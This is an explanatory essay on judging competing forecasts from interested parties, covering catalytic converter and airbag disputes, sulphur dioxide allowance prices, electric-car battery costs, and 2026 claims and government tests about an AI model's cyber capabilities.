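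Another option is to keep the parties' experts but question them together. Australian courts often do this, usually after the experts have met and written down where they agree and disagree. In the experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins, listeners did better when rival experts exchanged reasons, which gives some grounds for expecting joint questioning to help. In the Deepwater Horizon case, such a meeting might have established early that much of the dispute came down to the compressibility of the rock, though it wouldn't have produced the missing rock samples.

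## Catalytic converters and airbags

Nobody will ever know exactly how much oil reached the Gulf of Mexico, but a dispute over whether a new technology is ready usually gets settled, because somebody either builds it or doesn't. From the early 1970s, American carmakers had two such disputes with regulators, one about catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes, and the other about airbags. In both, the companies that called the technology too difficult or too expensive also decided how hard to work on it.

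### A 90% cut by 1975

At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut two pollutants, carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less of each than the 1970 limits allowed. Congress knew that carmakers couldn't yet do this and wanted to force them to learn how. It also had reason to distrust them, because in 1969 the Department of Justice had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of emission controls. That case ended in a negotiated settlement.

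The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe where a coating of platinum or a similar metal helps burn off the pollutants. If every car needed one, companies such as Engelhard, which made the catalysts, would sell about ten million a year. The carmakers would have to pay for them and risk losing sales.

The Act let carmakers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year delay. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, could grant it only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to comply, and effective technology wasn't available. Congress also wanted a neutral opinion, so it required him to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences. Volvo applied in March 1972, followed by Ford, General Motors (GM), Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester.

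### One car in five hundred

According to the federal appeals court's later ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Cir. 1973), the EPA had results from 500 test cars, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and similar devices. Only one car had met both limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to comply.

The Academy reported in January 1972 that the technology was not available "at this time". It added that the larger carmakers might still be able to make cars that qualified if owners could replace worn-out catalysts, petrol contained very little lead (which ruins the coating) and regulators averaged emissions across cars.

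Ruckelshaus refused the delay in May 1972. His staff argued that the raw test results were a poor guide, because the companies had tried out many devices, fuels and engine settings. They chose the cars with the best type of converter and forecast each car's emissions with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

They also adjusted the figures for lead in petrol, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement converter. Some of these changes raised the forecast and others lowered it.

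The deterioration factor mattered most. The EPA used about 0.8 for Ford's cars, which meant they would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.22 grams at 50,000 miles with the EPA's factor and 0.68 with the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor decided whether the car passed.

GM had done little testing with the best converters. The EPA therefore took emissions from GM cars without converters and assumed that a converter would work as well on them as it had on other companies' cars, mainly Fords. The whole forecast was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

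### Who has to prove what

The four American companies appealed, and in February 1973 the court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider. The court gave the carmakers the initial burden of proof because they held the data, and their failed tests were enough to suggest that the technology wasn't available. The EPA could answer with a forecast, since Congress expected the technology to improve before production began, but it had to show that its method was reliable. The court found too many unexplained assumptions, too many differences from the Academy's method and no estimate of the forecast's margin of error.

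The court also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, it might have to stop production in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. If it wrongly granted one, the air would be only slightly dirtier for a while, because the 1974 limits had already cut emissions a great deal.

George Allen, an EPA official, had argued the opposite at the hearings. He said the agency could correct a wrongly refused delay later by relaxing the limits, but probably couldn't correct a wrongly granted one, because companies would have relied on it. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had done the most to meet them, because its cars would cost more and drive worse than its rivals'.

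Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but thought judges should not assess technical methods. He wanted the carmakers to be able to question the agency's experts before it decided.

The court's rule about proof was a way of deciding under uncertainty, not a forecast that the carmakers were right. The court said it had "grave doubts" that the technology was available, but it also declined to accept the carmakers' own assumptions. If a wrong refusal would do four times as much harm as a wrong delay, a regulator should grant the delay unless the regulator is more than 80% sure that the technology will be ready. A regulator who is 75% sure should therefore grant the delay, although a forecaster with the same evidence should still report a 75% chance that the technology will be ready.

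### The second forecast and the compromise

The evidence had improved by the time new hearings began in March 1973. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's account of that evidence. Six cars in GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, at which point three met the limits and two more almost did. A GM witness testified, "We are on a very steep learning curve."

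The EPA's staff also rebuilt their forecast. They assessed each family of engines separately, ran 250,000 random simulations of how the official tests might turn out, and reported only results in which they had 95% confidence. They concluded that GM could meet the limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. The figure for the whole industry was at least 66%. Two months earlier, the court had described Ford as ahead of GM.

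In a new report, the Academy concluded that cars with converters would pass the official tests and that carmakers could mass-produce them. It doubted that the converters would keep working as well in customers' hands, and a majority of its committee thought a one-year delay would be prudent. It expected a 1975 car's emission controls to cost about $160 more than a 1973 car's.

The main remaining question was whether the industry could put a new device on every car in a single year without shortages or stoppages. GM thought serious problems were very likely. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this warning if only carmakers had given it, because they had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture". But Walker Manufacturing, which made containers for converters, gave the same warning more strongly, and the catalyst maker W. R. Grace gave a milder one. Other suppliers were more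 confident about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might go wrong. Ruckelshaus gave the suppliers' testimony weight because a delay would cost them money.

It was a claim against interest, but a weaker one than it seems, because the suppliers sold to the carmakers. Engelhard's representative testified that Chrysler had refused to buy from the company partly because of Engelhard's aggressive testimony in 1972. A supplier that hoped to sell to the carmakers for years might have gained more by supporting them than by winning one extra year of sales.

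The carmakers also disagreed with each other. Ford and GM both thought that a limited launch in California was feasible. Chrysler opposed even that, but it had spent only between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as either of them. Its prediction that it would fail may have been accurate, but the outcome depended partly on its own effort. Honda had a different interest. It had developed an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter, so strict limits would help it sell cars in America.

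On 11 April 1973, Ruckelshaus delayed the original limits by a year and set interim ones. California, which bought about a tenth of all new cars, got limits that he thought would require converters on every car. The rest of the country got looser limits that he expected most models to meet without converters.

| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
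| 1970 | 4.1 | 34 |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 1975, as Congress intended | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Time magazine reported that the compromise angered both sides. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it a capitulation to the industry, and GM's chairman said he was dismayed. Ruckelshaus expected carmakers to need converters on only 10% of the cars they sold outside California. Henry Ford II strongly doubted that his company could meet the limits without putting "expensive, untried catalysts" on most of its cars.

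### What the 1975 cars achieved

Henry Ford was right about the number of converters but wrong about the expense. *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports that 85% of 1975 cars had them. Part of the reason was the oil embargo that began in late 1973. Carmakers could have met the interim limits without converters, but their cars would have used more fuel. With a converter to clean the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for fuel economy.

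Chen and colleagues cite one set of estimates that puts the cost of meeting the interim limits at $207 to $352 per car, in 2002 dollars, compared with a 1974 model. After counting fuel and maintenance, analysts found that converters saved owners $65 to $310 overall.

Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 law, had a *Science* article by Constance Holden printed in the Congressional Record under the title *Clean Air Act* (Muskie, 1975). Holden wrote that in 1973 GM had called converters on its 1975 models out of the question, and that it now had them on 85% of its cars. This exaggerates GM's change of mind, since GM had told the 1973 hearings that a launch in California was feasible. But GM had warned against launching across the whole country in a single year, and it then came close to doing that.

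Holden also credited the 1975 cars with 83% of the final goal. The interim limits were 83% below the emissions of a car with no controls, but the law required a 90% cut from the 1970 limits. Compared with those, the interim limits were 63% lower for hydrocarbons and 56% lower for carbon monoxide. The original limits did not take effect until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and the EPA let about a third of 1981 and 1982 cars exceed the carbon monoxide limit.

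The carmakers' claim that they couldn't meet the original limits by 1975 therefore came true, but partly because it persuaded the regulator to move the deadline. The EPA's forecast that at least 66% of sales could comply was never tested. Counting the carmakers' claim as a correct forecast would overrate their judgement, and counting it as a wrong one would assume that the EPA's simulations were right. The fairest conclusion is only that the carmakers were too pessimistic about mass production and the cost of the first converters.

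The cost claims are also hard to compare. In March 1973 Chrysler warned in a full-page advertisement that the standards could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of buying and running a car. The Academy's estimate was $160. The midpoint, $730, doesn't estimate anything meaningful because the two figures measure different costs. Chrysler's included five years of fuel and maintenance, was based on a system with two catalysts and measured the increase from a 1970 car. The Academy's included only equipment and measured the increase from a 1973 car.

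### What an airbag would cost

The airbag dispute produced many more estimates, and later studies show what airbags cost to make. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) collects price estimates from 1976 to 1982. In 2002 dollars, the carmakers' estimates averaged $1,032 and those of regulators, insurers, suppliers and safety groups averaged $474. (These are the $579 and $266 from the start of this reference, adjusted for inflation.) The midpoint is $753.

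The best evidence about actual costs comes from three teardown studies that the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), commissioned after carmakers began selling airbags. Analysts took apart real systems, estimated what each would cost to make and added a standard markup to get a retail price.

| Study year | Car | Cars a year | Airbags | Price (2002 dollars) |
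|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ford Tempo | 25,000 | 1 | $1,233 |
| 1988 | Ford Tempo | 350,000 | 1 | $390 |
| 1988 | Ford Tempo, with automatic belts | 350,000 | 2 | $466 |
| 1992 | Four Toyota, Buick, Plymouth and Chevrolet models | 300,000 | 1 | $284–$387 |
| 1992 | Ford Crown Victoria | 300,000 | 2 | $417 |
| 2000 | Ford Taurus, Chrysler Cirrus and BMW Z3 | 250,000 | Presumably 2 | $370–$389 |

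The price of airbags in ordinary mass-produced cars was below even the lower of the two averages. The midpoint was nearly twice the price of one airbag in a mass-produced Tempo and about 60% to 100% above the price of two airbags in the other cars. Only luxury cars fell between the two averages, with two airbags at $610 in an Acura Legend and one at $492 in a Mercedes. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1982 range of $250 to $425 is about $445 to $760 in 2002 dollars, so it was also mostly too high.

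The teardown prices depend on the markup, which set them at about twice the manufacturing cost. If a carmaker charged 2.6 times the manufacturing cost, as GM did in some of its estimates, the Tempo's $390 would become about $505, which is just inside the range but still far below the midpoint.

### The assumption behind the gap

The carmakers' average was high mainly because many of their estimates were based on making few airbags. The table sorts some of the estimates by the number of cars assumed.

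| Cars a year with airbags | Carmakers (2002 dollars) | Regulators, suppliers and safety groups (2002 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000–200,000 | GM $2,039; Ford $1,476 | Automobile Occupant Protection Association $890 |
| 400,000–500,000 | GM $1,036 | Same association $498; Talley, a supplier, $519 |
| 750,000–1 million | GM $907; Ford $1,025 | Same association $427; Department of Transportation $349 |
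| 2 million, or nearly every car the company made | GM $344; Ford $419 | Same association $329; Talley $392; NHTSA $200 |

In the bottom row, the two sides almost agree. The carmakers' figures there, which came through the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, are close to what the teardown studies later found. NHTSA's $200 was much too low. A forecaster who had asked what airbags would cost if every car had them could have ignored the averages and used the carmakers' answer.

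The averages hid this because they mixed estimates for different volumes. This also affects the supporters' average, which matches the estimates that Abeles and colleagues list if one leaves out two expensive small-volume figures (a supplier's price for 10,000 sets of three airbags and NHTSA's range for Jaguar). With those included, it would be about $585.

Volume explains some of the gap, because a factory's tools cost about the same whether it makes 25,000 airbags or 350,000. But at 400,000 to 500,000 cars, GM's price was still about double the supporters' figures. Ford's price fell from $1,025 at 787,000 cars to $419 when nearly every Ford had an airbag, although Ford sold only 1.35 million cars in the United States in 1982. The occupant protection association's price fell by only 14% when volume doubled from 500,000 to one million cars. Ford's estimate for 200,000 cars was also higher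 than the teardown price for 25,000, though technical progress during the 1980s may explain some of that difference.

Markup explains part of the rest. In 1979 an official at the Department of Transportation wrote an internal memo containing confidential manufacturing costs, with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs". A safety campaigner later gave it to the press. GM expected to spend $221 on each airbag system if it made 400,000, and quoted a retail price of $581, or 2.6 times as much. NHTSA's usual markup of about 2 would have given $444. If GM made 3.5 million systems, it expected to spend only $96 on each. At the usual markup that comes to $193, the same price GM gave for fitting airbags to nearly every car. On these figures, markup accounts for $137 of the difference between $581 and $193, and volume for the other $251. Carmakers could also raise their estimates by spreading the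 cost of tools over an unusually short period.

John DeLorean, a former GM executive working as a consultant, said GM had used an unusual method because it opposed the rule. Using what he described as GM's normal method, he estimated $241 to $298 in 2002 dollars. His figures were slightly too low, but closer to the eventual price of one airbag than GM's public estimates for small volumes were.

The low volumes had some basis. The proposed rules let carmakers protect passengers with automatic seat belts, which were much cheaper, so few cars might have had airbags. When Ford offered an airbag as an option on the 1987 Tempo, it charged up to $815 and sold only 10,000 to 12,000 in the first year, reportedly at a loss. The teardown study also estimated $815, in the prices of the time, at a volume of 25,000 cars. The carmakers were therefore roughly right about what airbags would cost if few cars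 had them.

Whether that happened depended largely on the carmakers and the government. In 1989 the three big American carmakers sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags, and in 1990 they sold nearly two million. A law passed in 1991 made airbags compulsory in all new cars by the 1998 model year. So a forecaster in 1982 needed to estimate whether regulators would require airbags or let carmakers choose belts. If they required airbags, Ford's price would be about $419, and if they didn't, it might be $1,476. The average of the two prices, $948, was unlikely.

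### How many lives airbags would save

The airbag's supporters were much less accurate about its benefits. William Coleman, the Transportation Secretary in the mid-1970s, estimated that airbags would save more than 12,000 lives a year, and later forecasts ranged from 6,000 to 9,000. Abeles and colleagues report that, as of August 2003, NHTSA estimated airbags had saved a total of 12,776 lives, about as many as Coleman had expected each year.

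That comparison is unfair to the forecasts, because it takes many years to replace every car on the road. In 2003 about 138 million of the country's 216 million cars and light trucks had at least a driver's airbag. If that number had grown steadily from almost none in 1990, airbags would have saved about 14 lives a year for every million vehicles that had them. At that rate, airbags in all 216 million vehicles would save about 3,000 lives a year. NHTSA's estimate for 2017, when nearly every vehicle had airbags, was 2,790. Coleman's forecast was therefore about four times too high, and the later ones two to three times too high. NHTSA had championed airbags and had no reason to understate their benefits, so its low counts are fairly convincing.

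The carmakers seem to have offered no comparable public number, though a Ford spokesman called automatic protection devices unproven. A forecaster who treated their position as zero and took the midpoint between that and Coleman's estimate would have predicted 6,000 lives saved a year, about twice the true figure. The midpoint for cost was also nearly twice the true figure, so the forecaster's cost per life saved would have been about right, but only because the two errors offset each other.

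The two errors also came from different sides. NHTSA and its allies estimated cost fairly accurately but greatly overestimated how many lives airbags would save, so their accuracy on one question was a poor guide to their accuracy on the other.

Like the cost forecasts, the forecasts of lives saved depended on an assumption about what people would do. Regulators wanted airbags because so few Americans wore seat belts. An airbag saves fewer additional lives if the people in the car are already wearing belts, and by 2003, 49 states required them to. The carmakers had once opposed compulsory belt use, but they campaigned for it after Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a new rule in 1984 and promised to withdraw it if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. The campaign failed to stop the airbag, but it probably reduced the number of lives airbags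 could save.

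## Forecasts of pollution-control costs and electric-car batteries

A mass-produced airbag cost less than either side's average estimate. If that is common, the truth will often fall outside the range between two sides' claims, even when their incentives are opposed. Pollution rules are a good test because industry and regulators both forecast what a rule will cost, and economists have since studied the results of some of those rules.

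### The price of a ton of sulphur dioxide

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut these emissions to about half their 1980 level by creating a market in emission allowances. Each plant received a fixed number of allowances a year, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants that could cut their emissions cheaply could sell or save their spare allowances, and others could buy more. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 110 dirtiest plants. The second, from 2000, extended the programme to almost all the others.

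In theory, an allowance costs as much as removing one more ton of pollution, so its price can be used to test the forecasts. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, quote the EPA's head, Carol Browner, as saying in 1997 that industry had forecast a price of $1,500 for an allowance that was then selling for less than $100. EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009) gives the agency's own forecasts, which were also too high. A 1993 forecast by the utilities' research institute, the Electric Power Research Institute, was too high as well. Montero and Ellerman (1998) use it as their benchmark in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*.

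| Allowance price | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Industry forecast, according to Browner | 1,500 |
| EPA forecast, first phase | 250–500 |
| EPA forecast, second phase | 500–1,000 |
| Utilities' research institute, forecast for 1995 | 273 |
| Actual, first phase | Mostly 100–200, with a low of 65 |
| Actual, 2000 to late 2003 | Generally below 200 |

A forecaster who averaged industry's $1,500 estimate with the midpoint of the EPA's first-phase range would have predicted about $940. The average price in 1995 and 1996 was $105.

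The institute's forecast is more revealing than the $1,500 figure because strategic exaggeration can't easily explain its error. Utilities were deciding what equipment to buy, and a forecast that was too high or too low would cost them money, so the institute's figure was near the bottom of the EPA's range. It was still 2.6 times the actual price.

When Montero and Ellerman put actual events into a model of the market, the predicted price fell from $273 to $106. About 60% of the fall came from cheap low-sulphur coal. Railway deregulation in the 1980s had made it much cheaper to haul coal from Wyoming to Midwestern power stations. Many plants would have switched to this coal even without an acid rain law, so they had less pollution left to remove.

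Another 27% of the fall came from decisions that utilities couldn't reverse. Some had installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust gases, because they expected high allowance prices. A utility that has paid for a scrubber will keep running it as long as an allowance is worth more than the running cost. The scrubbers therefore kept cutting emissions after the price fell, which left more spare allowances on the market and helped to push the price below the forecast.

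### An argument over what the forecasts had been

Smith, Platt and Ellerman replied to Browner's comparison in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (1998). They denied that early estimates had ever exceeded $1,000 a ton. They wrote that estimates for the full programme had ranged from $225 to $500, and that analysts had expected lower costs until the second phase took full effect, about ten years later. They therefore considered it unfair to compare a first-phase price with a second-phase forecast. Because utilities could save allowances, a price of $500 in ten years would justify paying only about $232 now, at an 8% rate of return, which is still more than twice the actual price.

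They also objected that Browner had confused average and marginal cost. Montero and Ellerman report that the plants' cuts in 1995 cost an average of $187 a ton. New scrubbers removed 1.7 million tons at $267 a ton, switching coal removed another 1.7 million at $153, and a further 0.4 million cost nothing. The allowance price was lower than this average because it didn't reflect the money already spent on scrubbers. Smith and colleagues estimated an average cost of about $200 a ton in the first phase and expected $185 to $220 in the second.

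The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, partly funded the paper by Smith and colleagues. In 1990 a utility gained if Congress believed the programme would be expensive. By 1998 the EPA was using the low allowance price to defend new limits on soot and ozone, so the industry gained if people believed its old forecasts had been about right, and Browner had the opposite interest. A forecaster who wants a record of each side's errors should therefore look up the original estimates instead of relying on either side's later account of them.

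The reply is still mostly persuasive. Carlson and colleagues, who had no such funding, also call the comparison flawed, although they accept that some early estimates of marginal cost reached $1,500. Ellerman and Montero, in a paper the EPA helped to fund, conclude that costs were lower than expected but not as low as the more exaggerated claims suggested. Even on the comparison most favourable to the forecasters, the actual cost was at or slightly below the bottom of the range.

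The result also depends on when one checks the forecasts. The EPA proposed a much stricter limit in late 2003, and allowance prices began to climb. Hurricanes then disrupted natural gas supplies, and the price briefly reached about $1,600 in December 2005. The $1,500 forecast would have looked very accurate that month, although it was made for a different rule.

### How much trading saved

Browner and other officials credited the market for the low price. Carlson and colleagues found that most of the fall had other causes. In the decade before 1995, cheaper coal cut the cost of removing another ton by about $200 at a typical plant, and technical improvements cut it by almost $50. Plants could have used both under an ordinary emissions limit that let them choose how to comply. In 1995 and 1996 utilities spent about $300 million a year more than the cheapest possible solution required, so they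 had yet to realise most of the gains from trading.

Carlson and colleagues expected trading to save $784 million a year in the second phase, compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. Another academic team expected $1.92 billion, and the EPA expected at least $689 million. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015) used what plants did in 2002 and estimated savings of only $210 million to $240 million. The forecasts were too high partly because plants emitted more in 2002 than the final cap allowed, which left less to save.

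Chan and colleagues also found that trading moved emissions from thinly populated western areas to the more crowded east, which raised health damage by about $2.4 billion in 2002 compared with a scenario without trading. So the optimists overrated the market, though the pessimists had also overrated the cost of cutting emissions.

### Forecasts for dozens of rules

One programme is weak evidence, and people tend to remember the most embarrassing forecasts. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, looked for every rule with both a regulator's cost forecast and a detailed later study of the actual cost, and found 28. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated the cost of only 3. The 1999 version, which covers 25 of the rules, explains that a forecast counted as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated error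 range or, if it gave a single figure, within 25% of that figure. By that standard, 12 forecasts were too high, 2 were too low and 5 were accurate, and the evidence on the other 6 was unclear.

Harrington and colleagues give two main explanations. Regulators usually ignored technical change, because they had to show that companies could comply with equipment that already existed. They also overstated how much pollution a rule would remove. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, but only 60 comply. The total cost will be $12 million instead of $20 million, even though the estimate for each factory was right, and pollution will also fall by less than expected. Companies spent far less than forecast on a 1976 coke oven rule, mainly because many didn't fully comply.

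This is why forecasts of cost per unit look better than forecasts of total cost. The EPA and the workplace safety regulator overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. However, regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules in the sample that used markets or fees, such as the sulphur dioxide programme. Companies can comply with these rules in whatever way is cheapest, which makes their response hard to predict.

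Two other explanations bear on whether opposed interests correct each other. Regulators get much of their cost data from the industry they regulate, so the two sides' figures may share the same mistakes. Companies also complain loudly when a regulator's estimate is too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to study one that is too high. Harrington and colleagues suspect that these complaints remove the low errors and leave the high ones.

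Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, an EPA working paper, reviews other surveys of this kind.

| Survey | Whose forecasts | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US pollution rules of the 1970s | Industry | 4 | At most 1 |
| The same five rules | EPA | 3 | At most 2 |
| 12 US pollution and workplace rules (1997) | Mainly industry | 12 | 0 |
| 40 US rules, some also in Harrington's sample (2005) | Regulators | 16 | 12 |
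| Eight British rules (2006) | Regulators | 5 | 2 |

In the first two rows, industry's forecasts were too high for four of the five rules and the EPA's for three, so both were too high for at least two. The actual cost therefore fell between the two forecasts for at most three rules.

The larger surveys allow a rougher estimate of how often the actual cost falls between the regulator's and industry's forecasts. If industry's forecast is always too high, as in the 1997 survey, the range contains the actual cost whenever the regulator's forecast is too low. If half of the regulators' "accurate" forecasts were slightly too low, that would be about 24% of the rules that could be scored in Harrington's 1999 sample and 45% of those in the 2005 survey. These figures are guesses, since few studies scored both sides on the same rule, but neither supports relying on the range to contain the actual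 cost.

Simpson argues that such counts don't prove that regulators are biased, because costs can be skewed, with many rules turning out somewhat cheaper than expected and a few much more expensive. In one of Simpson's examples, the total cost is the product of two uncertain quantities, and the actual cost falls below an unbiased forecast 59% of the time. Simpson also compared forecast and actual costs for 18 rules and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average, though only one of those rules came from the EPA. Individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times that cost.

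This is a good defence of the regulators, but even if their estimates are unbiased on average, they make a poor lower limit for the range. If industry always overestimates and the regulator's estimate is too high 59% of the time, the range contains the truth in only 41% of cases.

### When the range did contain the cost

Chen and colleagues report that regulators typically underestimated the cost of controlling car emissions and that carmakers typically overestimated it. In an EPA study they cite, the agency's estimates were within 20% of the actual cost, while manufacturers' estimates ranged from 50% below it to 140% above it.

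Anderson and Sherwood (2002) seem to contradict this in *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs*. They found that everyone's forecasts for car and fuel rules tended to be too high, though the EPA's were the closest. But they measured changes in the prices that buyers paid, and Chen and colleagues found that carmakers didn't always pass on the full cost of emission controls. A forecast can therefore be too high as an estimate of price even if it is too low as an estimate of cost.

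Costs can also far exceed the regulator's forecast. The NADA, which represents American vehicle dealers, found that the EPA had underestimated the cost of its 2004–2010 limits on truck emissions by a factor of two to five. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, prices rose by more than $21,000, while the EPA had predicted $5,000. The dealers published this while fighting new fuel-economy rules, and some of their evidence came from surcharges that truck makers listed on invoices. Manufacturers can choose how much of a price rise to blame on the government, so the gap is probably smaller than the dealers' figures suggest. Even so, a forecaster who always went below the regulator's figure would have underestimated the cost for trucks.

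### An electric car by 1998

Battery forecasts eventually failed too, but they stayed roughly right for much longer than the sulphur dioxide forecasts, which were wrong within five years. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board required cars with no exhaust emissions to make up 2% of the seven largest carmakers' California sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, that meant battery-powered cars.

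The carmakers argued that no suitable battery would be ready. The lead-acid batteries of the time were heavy, gave a short range and wore out quickly. Battery developers were more hopeful. Ovonic, a Michigan company, was developing a nickel-metal hydride battery that stored about twice as much energy for its weight as lead-acid, and it argued that large orders would bring the price down. It needed those orders and the investors they would attract. Ovonic got part of its development money from a consortium of GM, Ford and Chrysler, which were fighting the rule at the same time. The consortium's long-term target was a battery that cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage.

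The Board asked a panel of independent battery experts to settle the question. In 1995 the panel concluded that advanced batteries would not be commercially available before 2000 or 2001. In March 1996 the Board dropped the 1998 and 2001 quotas but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In return, the carmakers promised to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road as a trial.

By the original deadline, GM was leasing a lead-acid car, the EV1, and Honda and Toyota had small fleets with nickel-metal hydride batteries. The technology worked, but it was expensive. A second panel estimated in 2000 that nickel-metal hydride batteries would still cost around $250 per kilowatt-hour in mass production, or about $7,500 for a modest car's battery. The Board weakened the 2003 requirement too.

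As with catalytic converters, the carmakers had some power to make their own forecast come true. But the panels, which did not sell cars, reached a similar view. Forecasts that the 1998 and 2003 deadlines would be missed proved correct, and later prices support the panels' view. Lithium-ion batteries, the type that eventually succeeded, still cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010.

Anyone who concluded that electric cars would stay too expensive was badly wrong. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of an electric-car battery pack at about $99 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a fifth of the second panel's estimate for mass production and less than half of the consortium's long-term target, about $230 in 2025 dollars. Battery cars reached a tenth of California's new-car sales in the early 2020s, nearly 20 years late.

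Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and the experts on the 1995 panel knew about them. But few people expected phone and laptop sales to fund two decades of improvement, or Chinese factories to produce car batteries on today's scale. The carmakers and Ovonic argued mostly about whether nickel-metal hydride batteries would get cheap enough. The batteries never did, so the more optimistic side was also wrong about how electric cars would succeed.

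This is shared error, as defined at the start. The change came from outside the industry in dispute, as cheap rail freight did in the sulphur dioxide case, and neither side had a reason to look for it. Correcting for each side's usual exaggeration would not have revealed it. A forecaster can ask what else might make the product cheaper, such as another industry that uses the same parts, and extend the range below the lower claim if something plausible turns up.

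The extension should be larger for distant dates, but the forecaster shouldn't move the whole estimate with it, because hoped-for technology often fails to arrive. When American regulators limited workers' exposure to lead in 1978, they expected new smelting methods to achieve much of the reduction. Harrington and colleagues report that the only American smelter to use one of these methods went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and that another method was still "on the horizon" in 1995.

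## AI capability claims by developers, rivals and independent testers

Outsiders can test an AI system once its developer gives them access, so people can settle arguments about what it can do much faster than arguments about what an airbag or a battery would cost, which took years. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap in cybersecurity skill. By mid-June, a government institute and an independent research group had published evidence on the claim.

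### Who said what about Mythos

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to about fifty organisations instead of the public, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could repair their software first. Participants would have to pay once the free use ran out, so Anthropic stood to gain customers as well as a reputation for having the most capable model.

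Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accused its rival Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Some security firms also had money at stake. Writing for AISLE in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort said that small, cheap models had recovered much of the same analysis as Mythos, and concluded that the advantage lay in the system built around a model. AISLE sells such a system, which finds and fixes software flaws.

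AISLE's test was easier than the task Anthropic had given Mythos, because its researchers gave each model the relevant piece of code and hints. All eight models recognised one of the flaws, but only one model fully identified the other. When another security company, Semgrep, gave leading older models the right files without hints, none found either flaw.

Commentators had less money at stake but had reputations to protect. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising the AI industry, bet in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", though he hadn't been able to use it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had told viewers that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew that claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*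 and put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50%.

Almost no one in the dispute gave a number. One side said "leap" and the other "hype", but neither word specifies which skill had improved or what the model was compared with.

### The government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it. On average it completed 22 of the steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

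AISI then received a newer version of Mythos, tested it, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table shows how many of ten attempts each model completed, including on a second simulation called "Cooling Tower".

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
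| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

Anyone who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos could reasonably call them equal. The newer version did better, but ten attempts is a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones and succeeded nine times between them, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes chance a less likely explanation.

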